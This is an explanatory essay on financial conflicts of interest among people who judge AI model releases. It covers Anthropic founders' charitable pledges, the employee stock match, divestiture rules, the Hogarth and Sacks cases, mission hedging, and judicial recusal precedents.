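| Irrevocable gift of shares to a donor-advised fund | The fund, unless it has signed its votes away | For the donor's own wealth, at once; for the charitable money, when the fund sells | The donor can't recover the shares but can recommend other charities |
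| Completed sale and gift of the cash | The buyer | On the sale | The donor can't recover the money |

The founders have made a public statement, the weakest of these. A founder who dropped it would lose some reputation and keep $16 billion.

A contract would give a charity something to enforce, although American courts don't enforce every promise to a charity, and a charity might not want to sue a donor it hopes will give again. A contract meant to reduce a conflict should specify shares rather than a dollar amount. Suppose a founder with $20 billion in shares promises 80 percent of them, and the price then falls by 4 percent. He loses $160 million himself, and the charity's expected gift shrinks by $640 million. If he had promised $16 billion instead, he would still owe all of it, and the whole $800 million loss would come out of the $4 billion he meant to keep.

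A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that takes irrevocable gifts and lets the donor advise on where the money goes. The donor can no longer get richer from the donated shares, but if their price falls before the fund sells them, he has less money to direct to charity. Canelakes notes that these funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay in them for years. Donors also don't always give up the votes with the shares. Dario Amodei, for example, votes the stock of two charities under the proxies that Rijo describes.

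Only a sale ends the exposure of both the donor and the charity, and the founders must wait to sell. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, or until after the company's third-quarter 2027 results if those come sooner. They may be able to sell a portion after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027. They will still own the locked-up shares when Anthropic decides in January 2027 whether to extend its training delay.

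### Whether a donor stops caring about the price

If a founder keeps his pledge, a 4 percent fall costs him $160 million instead of $800 million. He could cut his exposure much further without losing influence. Sataua reports that a founder needs to keep only 2 percent of his Class A shares to continue helping direct the founders' controlling vote. With that holding, the same fall would cost him $16 million.

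The other $640 million belongs to charity, and he may care about that as well. Let *w* be the value he puts on a dollar for his chosen causes, compared with a dollar of his own. The fall then matters to him as much as a personal loss of:

$160 million + *w* × $640 million

If *w* is 0, he cares only about his own $160 million. If *w* is 0.5, the fall is as bad for him as losing $480 million. If *w* is 1, it is as bad as losing the full $800 million, so the pledge has not weakened his reason to avoid a delay.

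Most people value their own money more than a charity's, so their *w* is below 1. Someone who will have $4 billion left after giving away the rest is unusual, because it is hard to think of anything another $160 million would let him buy. The founders also seem to care about charity more than most people do. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts how Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, became friends as doctoral students on a drive they spent discussing which causes do the most good. For people like that, *w* could be above 1, and the pledge would then give them a stronger reason to want a high share price.

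Anyone deciding whether to delay a model is entitled to consider the charity's loss. If saving a life costs $5,000, $640 million would save 128,000 people. But they should weigh those lives only after someone has estimated how dangerous the model is, because the lives are not evidence about the model. A founder who lowers his estimate from 20 percent to 5 percent because of them has formed a motivated belief, just as he would have if he had wanted the money for himself.

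The cause a donor chooses makes some difference. If he wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, releasing a dangerous model would defeat his purpose. But he could also tell himself that a higher share price will pay for more safety research.

In Moore and colleagues' role-plays, agents on a fixed fee still favored their clients, so people do seem to bend their judgment for someone else's gain. A founder who gives up all personal gain from his shares might therefore keep some of his bias if he wants the charity receiving them to do well.

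That evidence is indirect, because no charity was involved. A donor who has followed a chosen cause for years is probably more attached to it than an agent is to a client he represents for an afternoon. The donor may also feel less need to check whether his advice is right, because he can believe he is acting generously when it raises money for a cause such as malaria treatment.

If attachment to the cause is what matters, a founder could reduce it by letting an independent foundation choose the recipients. He would then know only that the money was going to charity.

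### The record of the Giving Pledge

All this assumes that the founders keep their promise. The best-known comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers promise to give most of their wealth to charity, in their lifetimes or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington, examined the 22 American signers who had died. It counted a pledge as fulfilled if the person's lifetime gifts and bequests were at least half of the sum of those gifts and their final net worth. Chuck Feeney had given away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. The institute lists eight others who gave at least half and 13 who gave less, so nine of the 22, or 41 percent, fulfilled the pledge. A lower figure of 36 percent also circulates, apparently because it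 leaves out Feeney.

The counting rule understates early giving when the donor's remaining wealth grows. If a woman gives away $1 billion of her $2 billion and the remaining billion grows to $3 billion before she dies, she scores 25 percent, even though she gave half of what she had at the time. Some of the 13 may also score higher once their estates are settled. Anthropic's founders have promised a share of their equity, so a founder who gives away 80 percent of his shares has kept his pledge regardless of how the share price changes afterwards.

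Twenty-two people are too few to predict what seven much younger founders will do, but their record is a reason not to treat the pledge as certain. Suppose a founder has a 41 percent chance of giving the full 80 percent and otherwise gives nothing. A 4 percent fall in the share price would then cost him personally about $538 million on average, compared with $160 million if he were sure to give.

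People also change their minds while they are alive. The investor Peter Thiel has reportedly encouraged Elon Musk, who signed the Giving Pledge, to abandon it (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

A donor can keep a pledge and still have the conflict for decades. Signers of the Giving Pledge can fulfill it in their wills, and a founder who left his Anthropic stock to charity this way would be exposed to its price for the rest of his life.

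### The employee match

Some Anthropic staff have gone further than the founders by already putting shares into donor-advised funds. About half of the staff take part in a scheme in which the company adds its own stock to what they pledge. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. She cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.

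The match may encourage people to give away stock they would otherwise have kept, but it can also bias their judgment by increasing what their chosen causes would lose if the share price fell. Suppose the safety officer pledges half of her $6 million in stock, and the company matches her three for one. She keeps $3 million, and her chosen causes will receive $12 million. Before the pledge, a 4 percent fall in the share price would have cost her $240,000 and her causes nothing. Now it would cost her $120,000 and her causes $480,000.

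If she cared only about her own money, the pledge would have halved her conflict. But if she values a charity's dollar at more than 25 cents of her own, the pledge gives her more reason to oppose a delay. That threshold is the same however much of her stock she pledges, but it rises to 50 cents with a one-for-one match.

Anthropic could avoid this by matching in cash, but $53 billion is about two thirds of what it raised in its stock market listing. Paying in stock also lets it treat the cost as a non-cash expense, which it reported to prospective investors, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. A cheaper remedy would be for the charitable funds to sell the shares on dates fixed in advance. The officer would then know that a decision she makes next year can't affect money her causes received this year.

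The match hardly affects who controls the company. Pollard reports that Anthropic makes the match in Class N stock, which has no vote in ordinary matters. Those shares generally become voting stock when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, who would then have the votes.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic set up its own charitable vehicle, the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary that might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. The fund may not use its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

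This money gives people who own no stock an interest in the share price. Anthropic's board ultimately controls the fund, and directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to hold a majority of the board's seats. If the share price falls by 4 percent, the fund loses $2.8 billion that those directors could have spent on the public. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation are in much the same position because the foundation owns stock.

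The board may add another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50.

A threshold can make a small change in the stock price worth a great deal. Suppose the stock is at $122 and directors expect a new model to raise it by 4 percent, to $126.88. The fund's existing shares would gain about $4.1 billion. Crossing the threshold would also let the board add about 339 million shares worth about $43 billion, more than ten times that gain. A director who wants to help displaced workers would have a strong reason to hope that the model is safe to release that month.

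The board doesn't have to add the shares, and Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance and its valuation milestones. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by averaging the price over a year or more, so that no single release would determine whether the company reached a milestone. It could also add a small number of shares for each 1 percent rise instead of a large block at every 50 percent.

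In an announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee scheme will together dedicate roughly 20 percent of the company's shares to the public good. The founders' pledges cover about 8 percent of the company, so about two fifths of that total still depends on promises the founders can withdraw.

### Dustin Moskovitz's transfer

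Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report in which a spokesman says that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025. The couple did not want to profit personally from selling it on the stock market. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

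If the transfer was irrevocable, it did more for the couple's independence than a promise could. But the spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares, who votes them, or whether the couple advise on how it spends the money. Moskovitz could settle this by naming the nonprofit and publishing the terms of the gift.

Moskovitz has since said that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. If investors expected a slowdown, the nonprofit's holding might lose value, so he is at least willing to argue against the nonprofit's financial interest. But he was worried about AI long before 2025, and he might have said the same while he still owned the stock.

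### Charities that expect the money

Moskovitz is also the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Such groups may have to judge Anthropic's models or policies, and they can have a financial conflict even if they own no shares, because they hope for donations from shareholders.

Charities began preparing before much of the money was available. Pollard describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investment to supply many more of the mobile phones its recipients need. Coefficient Giving, the funder that Moskovitz and Tuna set up, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly doesn't assess AI models, so its hopes for the money can't distort a judgment that anyone relies on. But if an AI safety group that assesses models hires ten researchers in expectation of the same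 money, that expectation could distort its assessments.

That group may have more to lose from offending its donors than from a fall in the share price. Suppose it spends $10 million a year and gets $3 million of that from Anthropic's employees. If a 4 percent fall in the price reduced their gifts by the same proportion, the group would lose $120,000. If it published a report that offended those donors and they all stopped giving, it would lose $3 million, 25 times as much. Donors who have already put their shares into donor-advised funds could also stop supporting the group, because they can recommend a different charity next year.

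The bias doesn't have to favor Anthropic. Some of its employees will give to safety groups because they fear what AI might do, and a group that depends on those donors has a reason to find danger. An outsider reading the group's report can't easily tell whether that pressure or the pressure to favor Anthropic was stronger.

METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. That rule protects it well, but it means giving up more money as those employees make up a larger share of the field's likely donors. A group that can't afford to refuse could limit how much it takes from the staff of any one company, or ask for several years' funding in advance. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Their movement, which tries to direct donations where they do the most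 good, had lost a major backer when Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud.

Donors could also give through a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients and don't pass on donors' complaints. This would protect recipients from individual donors, but the managers would need to sell any AI stock quickly, or the fund itself would have a stake in AI companies. Cash gifts can also create a conflict. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and anyone who reads that group's views on Anthropic should know about the gift.

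### Concentrated wealth and biased judgment

The founders did not offer their pledge as a remedy for bias. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Fore, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem.

The pledge would make a real difference to that problem if the founders keep it. Their combined holdings would fall from $140 billion to $28 billion at the offer price. They would still have $4 billion each, and they might keep a good deal of power over the money they give away. Sataua notes that they could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, and a founder who runs his own foundation still decides who gets the money. Payments to millions of poor households, by contrast, would spread both the wealth and the power that comes with it.

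The pledge has so far done very little to remedy bias. The founders still own the shares and have the right to keep them, and many of the causes they might support would also gain from a high share price. Anthropic's critics can't fairly call the pledge a failed safeguard, because the founders made it for another purpose, but it also isn't evidence that the founders can judge AI risk impartially.

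The founders could serve both aims by signing a contract now to transfer 80 percent of their shares to independent charities on the first day the lock-up allows. The contract would require the charities to sell the shares within a few months and give the founders no right to vote them. Each founder would then own about $4 billion of stock. A 4 percent fall would still cost him $160 million, more than 600 times what the safety officer stands to lose.

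## Selling holdings before taking a role

Anthropic's founders can't yet sell the shares they have pledged, but someone about to take a job judging AI companies can often sell her shares in them before she starts. Governments have detailed rules for such sales because officials often come from the industries they will oversee.

### The steps in order

Suppose the safety officer with $6 million of her company's stock is about to join a government institute that tests AI models. A thorough sale has five steps:

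1. She lists every holding that could depend on AI, including shares, options, fund interests and whatever her husband and children own.
2. Someone without a stake decides which of these her work could affect. Her old company's stock is an obvious case, but if its model fails a test, a competitor's shares might rise.
3. She sells those holdings or gives them away irrevocably.
4. The institute checks the sales against records from her broker or the company.
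5. She agrees not to buy the shares back while she has the job, or for a period afterwards.

The last step, waiting a year before buying shares again, prevents a conflict in the opposite direction. If she planned to buy back the same number of shares on the day she left, a 4 percent fall in the price would save her $240,000, so she would have a reason to find the model dangerous. After a year, her decisions at the institute will have less effect on the price she pays.

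She should finish selling before she sees any test results, because bias can survive a sale.

### What US law requires

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they know they have a financial interest. The law also counts the interests of their spouses, minor children and business partners, of organizations they serve as directors, trustees or employees, and of employers with whom they are negotiating about a job.

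This standard is much broader than a ban on owning shares. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation aren't federal officials, but if the standard applied to them, each would have a conflict in any decision that affected OpenAI's value, because the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company.

Section 208 allows an official to keep her shares if she stays out of matters that would affect their value, but the head of an AI testing institute who did that might be unable to do most of her job.

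The law also lets the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict rules in the executive branch, exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an official's work. If it exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in any one company, a 4 percent fall in the share price would cost an official with the maximum holding $600, which is unlikely to sway her. But if she had $15,000 in each of 20 AI companies and a pause in AI development cut all their prices by 40 percent, she would lose $120,000. Any such exemption for officials working on AI should therefore also limit their total holdings in the industry.

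For larger interests, an official can ask for a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a conflict. She must disclose the interest in full, and whoever is responsible for her appointment must find in advance that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect her integrity. The test is looser for members of advisory committees, because the appointing official may certify that the need for a member's services outweighs the potential conflict, so a valuable enough expert can keep a large stake.

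In both cases, the person who wants to hire the expert also decides whether her stake is acceptable. A company that copied this system would do better to give the decision to someone who doesn't need the post filled.

### Deferring the tax

Selling can bring forward a large tax bill. If the safety officer's $6 million in stock cost her $500,000, she has a gain of $5.5 million and would owe $1.375 million at a 25 percent tax rate.

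US officials can postpone this tax, but not cancel it, with a certificate of divestiture, according to a US Department of Agriculture pamphlet for its staff. Congress created the certificates in 1989, according to the Office of Government Ethics, for people who sell property to comply with conflict rules or because a congressional committee requires the sale as a condition of confirmation. The official must get the certificate before she sells. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certificates of Divestiture*, she must also reinvest the proceeds within 60 days in permitted property, such as a diversified fund.

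If the officer's investments grow by 5 percent a year, deferring $1.375 million in tax for ten years would earn her about $865,000 before tax. That gain is a better measure of the certificate's value to her than the whole tax bill, because she would normally have owed the tax whenever she sold. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists attracting and retaining highly qualified people as one purpose of reducing the tax burden.

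Employees of AI companies can't get certificates of divestiture, which let people defer capital gains tax when they sell holdings to avoid a conflict of interest. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Divestiture of Stock and Purchase of Bonds by Incoming Secretary* explains that the program is for government officers and employees, and that the sale must be reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. A company that required its safety staff to sell could compensate them in cash for paying the tax early. Congress could also extend the certificates to people who sell stock to join an independent AI auditor.

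### Why a blind trust is not enough

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what the trust buys or sells. But she knows what she put in. If the safety officer moves her $6 million in stock into a blind trust, she knows the next day that a 4 percent fall would still cost her $240,000.

The trust begins to help once the trustee may have sold the stock. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the trustee has sold it, her expected loss falls to $72,000. Requiring the trustee to sell everything by a fixed date would bring that loss to zero, but a direct sale would do so sooner. If nobody can sell the shares because the company is private, the trust does almost nothing to reduce the conflict.

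Blind trusts are more useful for preventing insider trading, since an official who can't choose her investments can't use confidential information to pick them. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that President Trump has no blind trust and has continued to trade stocks in office while resisting calls to slow AI development. A blind trust would have put a trustee in charge of the trades, but it would have done little about his family's AI-related businesses, because he knows what they are.

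### Ian Hogarth: a price fixed on the first day

In June 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. He had stakes in several companies that the taskforce might examine. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists what he did about these stakes.

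Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in a fourth company, Faculty, although the department considered it outside the taskforce's scope. The sale price was the value of the shares when he became chair, so he gained nothing from later events.

Private shares can take months to sell, but fixing the price on the day the seller starts the role can end their exposure immediately. If a stake was worth £1 million that day and £3 million when the sale went through, the seller would receive £1 million. The buyer must also be required to pay £1 million if the shares have fallen, because otherwise the seller could still lose money.

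Hogarth did not sell his shares in Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, but arranged not to gain personally from them. The register does not describe the arrangement. A similar scheme would be easier to assess if its terms stated who gets any proceeds and whether the official has a say in how the recipient spends them.

He also remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to give up direct economic interests in those companies, except for small passive stakes held through shared funds. He agreed these terms with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. DSIT also promised regular checks as the taskforce's scope changed when it announced his appointment. Such checks matter in AI because a company that sells office software may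 release a powerful model a year later.

### David Sacks: waivers for what remained

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. He was a part-time "special government employee", a position the law limits to 130 days of service. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cites reports from December 2024 that the planned role had shrunk because Sacks did not want to divest from Craft.

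Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks himself. A White House memo reported by Axios (2025) in June indicated that he was also selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta. He later said that he had also sold a stake in the chip company Groq and had missed "massive gains" on his AI holdings, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*.

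But Sacks also kept a great deal. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* describes two waivers that allowed this, one for crypto in March 2025 and one for AI in June. The crypto waiver let him keep private holdings worth less than 3.8 percent of his investments. These included stakes in the custody firm BitGo and the Bitcoin developer Lightning Labs, which Fortune (2025) put at 2.5 and 1.1 percent of his assets. The White House reasoned that such small shares of his wealth were unlikely to affect his integrity.

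For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8 percent is $38 million. A percentage test makes some sense, because a billionaire may care less about losing $1 million than most people do. But it lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes, and it works badly for venture capital, where investors hope that one company's gains will cover the losses from all the failures. If a stake worth 1 percent of someone's wealth rises fiftyfold, that person's wealth grows by about half.

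Sacks and Craft also kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Public Citizen's *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* cites a New York Times count of at least 449. These counts may exaggerate the conflict, since "ties to AI" could describe almost any software company. But the policies Sacks promoted could affect small companies as much as large ones. In December 2025, after Sacks had argued for it, Trump signed an order aimed at undoing some state AI laws. The investor Marc Andreessen had called a patchwork of such laws "a startup killer". If Andreessen was right, the order helped the kind of startups Craft invests in, and selling the xAI and Meta holdings did not remove that conflict.

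Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Both points may be true, but an official can lose money overall and still gain from a particular decision. As for the approval, Warren's letter quotes the crypto waiver's statement that the final decision belonged to the agency, in this case the White House.

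Sacks may have given the same advice without any of these investments. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks's AI policy, told the reporter that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts. But outsiders had little information to judge by. Warren complained that they could not verify the claims in the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, and *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* reports that his public filings did not make clear what he had sold.

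Hogarth's register also has gaps and gives no values. The larger difference is that Hogarth had to give up any personal gain from the AI companies his institute might examine, whereas Sacks could keep his remaining stakes while working on the same industry, as long as they were found too small to matter.

Sacks left the adviser post in March 2026, when his 130 days ran out, and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). If he needs a waiver there, the White House may be able to grant it under the looser test for advisory committees. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him saying fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

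### Moving between AI companies and government

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former energy official, while Burns was still being hired, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

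Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites Washington Post sources who said that officials had pushed Burns out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Section 208 would have applied to any shares he still had in either company, but if the sources are right, selling them could not have saved his job, because the objection was to his past employment.

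His case also shows a risk in selling early. If the safety officer sold $6 million in stock to take a government job and lost the job a week later, she would have sold the shares without getting to keep the job. She could instead sign a contract to sell them at the price on her first day, but only if she starts. She would then have no stake once she began work, and would keep her shares if the offer fell through.

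People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to Britain's prime minister, took a job with Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest, since much of that research involves AI. Selling shares would not remove the conflict, because it comes from his job at Anthropic. Under a rule like section 208, Anthropic's financial interests would count as Clifford's own, and he would have to stay out of any decision at ARIA that affected them.

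That law also covers an official who is negotiating for a job, but not one who only hopes to return to the industry. A cooling-off period after she leaves government would make returning less attractive.

### Shares nobody can buy, and funds everyone owns

Some private companies forbid employees to sell their shares. An official who can't sell could irrevocably assign any future proceeds to a charity she doesn't run, which removes her personal gain even though the shares stay in her name. An AI company could also agree to buy back the stock of anyone who leaves for a public role. An independent valuer should set the price, because a generous offer from the company would look like a payment to its future regulator.

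Index funds are easy to sell, but many people rely on them for their savings. Conflict-of-interest rules usually let people keep them, on the assumption that no single decision can change a whole fund's value much. That assumption can be wrong for someone advising on an industry-wide AI pause, who might do better to move her savings into bonds.

### Mission hedging

Some people who worry about AI keep AI shares, a strategy known as mission hedging. They argue that the shares will be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when money for safety work may be most useful. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for investing part of its funds in AI and chip stocks.

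Suppose a donor has $1 million for AI safety and thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She can buy AI shares or a diversified fund, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI shares | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Value of diversified fund | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
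| Good done per dollar | 3 | 1 | |

Both investments pay the same amount on average, but the shares produce 0.5 × 2.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 4 million units of good, while the fund produces 0.5 × 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 million. The shares do a third more good because they pay more when money is more useful.

The advantage depends on safety money being scarce when progress is fast. Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged far more than $100 billion in stock to charity, and those gifts will also be largest if AI companies do well. If some of that money goes to safety work, an extra dollar might do less good when progress is fast than when it is slow, in which case the diversified fund would be the better choice. A catastrophe could also come too soon after the shares rise for anyone to spend the proceeds.

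The argument has a more serious problem when the shareholder can influence how fast AI advances. Suppose the donor also sits on a panel that decides whether to release a powerful model, and a release would raise the chance of fast progress from 50 to 60 percent. Her shares would then be worth $1.7 million on average, so voting for the release would earn her safety fund $200,000 from the outcome she is supposed to help prevent. If she held the diversified fund instead, her vote would not affect its value.

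She could miss this if she counts only the good her money can do. By that measure, the release looks beneficial because it raises the expected good from her shares from 4 to 4.7. The measure leaves out the harm that made the money so useful. If she subtracted a large enough amount for the danger itself, the release would look like a mistake.

Mission hedging can make sense for a donor with no say over AI companies or policy, but it is a poor reason for a safety officer or regulator to keep her stock. If a hedge is worth having, a separate foundation could hold the shares and pay for safety research, as long as the people who judge the models don't run the foundation or expect grants from it.

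## Stepping aside from particular decisions

Someone who keeps her shares can still leave a particular decision to somebody else. Courts have long relied on recusal, which suits them because another judge without a stake can usually take the case. But in an AI company, most of the people who understand the decision may own the same stock.

### When a judge must step aside

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned a village mayor who tried people accused of breaking Prohibition laws. He received fees only when he convicted someone, which added $696.35 to his salary. The Court held that a judge with a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in a conviction denies the defendant due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees. The defendant didn't have to prove that the money had swayed the mayor.

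In Ward v. Monroeville, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a mayor whose court raised money for his village rather than for him. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation are in a similar position when they judge a release that could change the value of the stock the Foundation owns.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009) went further, because the judge had no financial stake in the case. A jury had awarded $50 million against a coal company, whose head then spent heavily to help elect Justice Benjamin to the court that would hear the appeal. Benjamin refused at least three times to recuse himself, and his court overturned the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should have stepped aside.

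Benjamin had examined his own motives and found no bias, but the Court used an objective test. The test is whether, on "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", an interest of this kind creates too great a risk of bias. An objective test suits motivated belief because a sincere person can examine her motives and miss a bias. In Moore and colleagues' role-plays, agents noticed only a small part of their own bias.

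Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that the test was too vague for judges to know when to step aside. Researchers who study judges and campaign finance agree with the majority, but they wrote for Emory Law that the ruling was so closely tied to its facts that it has made little difference in practice.

Federal judges have a much clearer rule. Section 455 of the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* requires a judge to step aside if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child living with her has a financial interest, "however small", in a party. She must keep track of her own holdings and make a reasonable effort to learn about theirs. Government officials can sometimes get a waiver for a conflict, but the parties to a case can't waive a judge's financial interest, according to White House papers on the bill behind this rule.

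The rule can remove a judge who would have been fair. In *Cement Antitrust Litigation*, Judge Muecke stepped aside because his wife owned stock in some of the parties, and wrote that he did so "not because I feel a sense of conflict". He thought the rule was foolish, but he could apply it without deciding whether he was biased.

Congress later allowed judges to keep some cases by selling the stake. According to FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 455*, a judge may keep a case if the stake came to light after she had received the case and spent substantial time on it, and if she or the family member who holds the stake then sells it. The exception doesn't apply if the outcome could substantially affect the stake's value. A judge whose husband turns out to own $2,000 of stock in a huge company could therefore finish a case about a small unpaid bill once he sold the stock. The safety officer with $6 million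 in stock could not use such an exception for a release that might move the share price by 4 percent. The limit makes sense because advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment stayed biased after their bonus ended, and a stake that the outcome could barely affect has probably left less bias behind.

### How judges broke the rule

The Wall Street Journal investigation *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law by Hearing Cases* (Grimaldi, Jones and Palazzolo, 2021) identified 685 lawsuits in which a judge or the judge's family owned stock in a company involved, about five for each of the 131 judges. Around two thirds of federal district judges had disclosed holdings of individual stocks, and nearly one in five of those judges had heard at least one case involving such a holding. *Justice Roberts gets it wrong*, by the ethics watchdog CREW, notes that 61 judges traded shares in a company while it had a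 case before them, which goes beyond overlooking an old investment.

After the Journal contacted the judges, 56 of them told court clerks to notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, which could then go to new judges. Roberts blamed a "serious problem of inadequate ethics training", according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. Training might help judges who didn't understand the rule, but it would do less about the courts' failure to catch the many violations that reporters found. Courts screen cases with software, but it can check only the holdings that judges enter.

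Congress responded with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of 2022, which requires judges to report stock trades promptly and the courts to publish judges' financial disclosures online. Litigants and reporters can now find a conflict sooner, perhaps while the case is open. But judges may still own individual stocks, so someone has to notice each conflict. An AI company could avoid much of this problem by checking its own stock records for directors' holdings before each decision, instead of asking directors to remember what they own.

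Indirect stakes are harder to detect. Law360's *Judge Says BlackRock Stake Doesn't Warrant IP Case Recusal* reports that a judge stayed on several patent lawsuits brought by Monolithic Power Systems although he owned stock in BlackRock, an investment company that held more than 10 percent of Monolithic. Anyone who owns shares in Amazon or Google has a similar indirect stake in Anthropic. A small holding would hardly change in value if Anthropic delayed a model, but a company's recusal rule should state whether it counts as a conflict.

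### Whether judges with stock rule differently

In the cases the Journal found, about two thirds of the rulings on contested motions favored the judge's financial interest, according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how judges who owned no stock would have ruled. If they had sided with the same companies 60 percent of the time, owning stock might account for about 7 percentage points, but it would account for nothing if they had done so 67 percent of the time.

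*Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations* (Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov, 2021) makes a better comparison. It studies judges who owned stock in other companies in a litigant's industry. Section 455 usually allows these judges to stay on the case because the companies whose stock they own aren't parties to it. But a ruling can affect those companies too. For example, if it protects one drug company from a type of claim, similar claims against its competitors can become less likely to succeed.

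Judges who owned stock in a company's industry were less likely to rule against the company when it was the defendant, and awarded the other side less. They were also more likely to rule for the company when it was the plaintiff, and awarded it more. A general sympathy for plaintiffs or for defendants couldn't produce both results.

Courts assign district judges to cases at random, so the judges in the study couldn't pick cases that would help their portfolios. But their stock holdings weren't random. A judge who admires drug companies might buy their shares and also believe their lawyers, and would rule the same way after selling the shares. Knill and colleagues found that better knowledge of the industry did not explain their results. Another version of *Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations* also looks separately at large stakes and at which rulings appeals courts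 reversed. These checks make it more likely that the money itself affects rulings, though they can't completely rule out admiration as the cause.

The rulings also can't show whether judges knowingly favored their own interests or sincerely found the company's case stronger. Recusal would have worked either way, as long as the replacement owned no stock in the industry. For AI companies, the study is a reason to count shares in competitors as conflicts too. If a director's vote could lead regulators to restrict every powerful model, her shares in another AI company might also lose value.

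### When everybody has a stake

In United States v. Will (1980), federal judges challenged laws in which Congress had blocked or reduced their scheduled pay rises. Every federal judge, including the justices of the Supreme Court, had a financial interest in the question. The Court heard the case anyway under the old rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a conflict sit if the people bringing the case would otherwise have no court to hear it.

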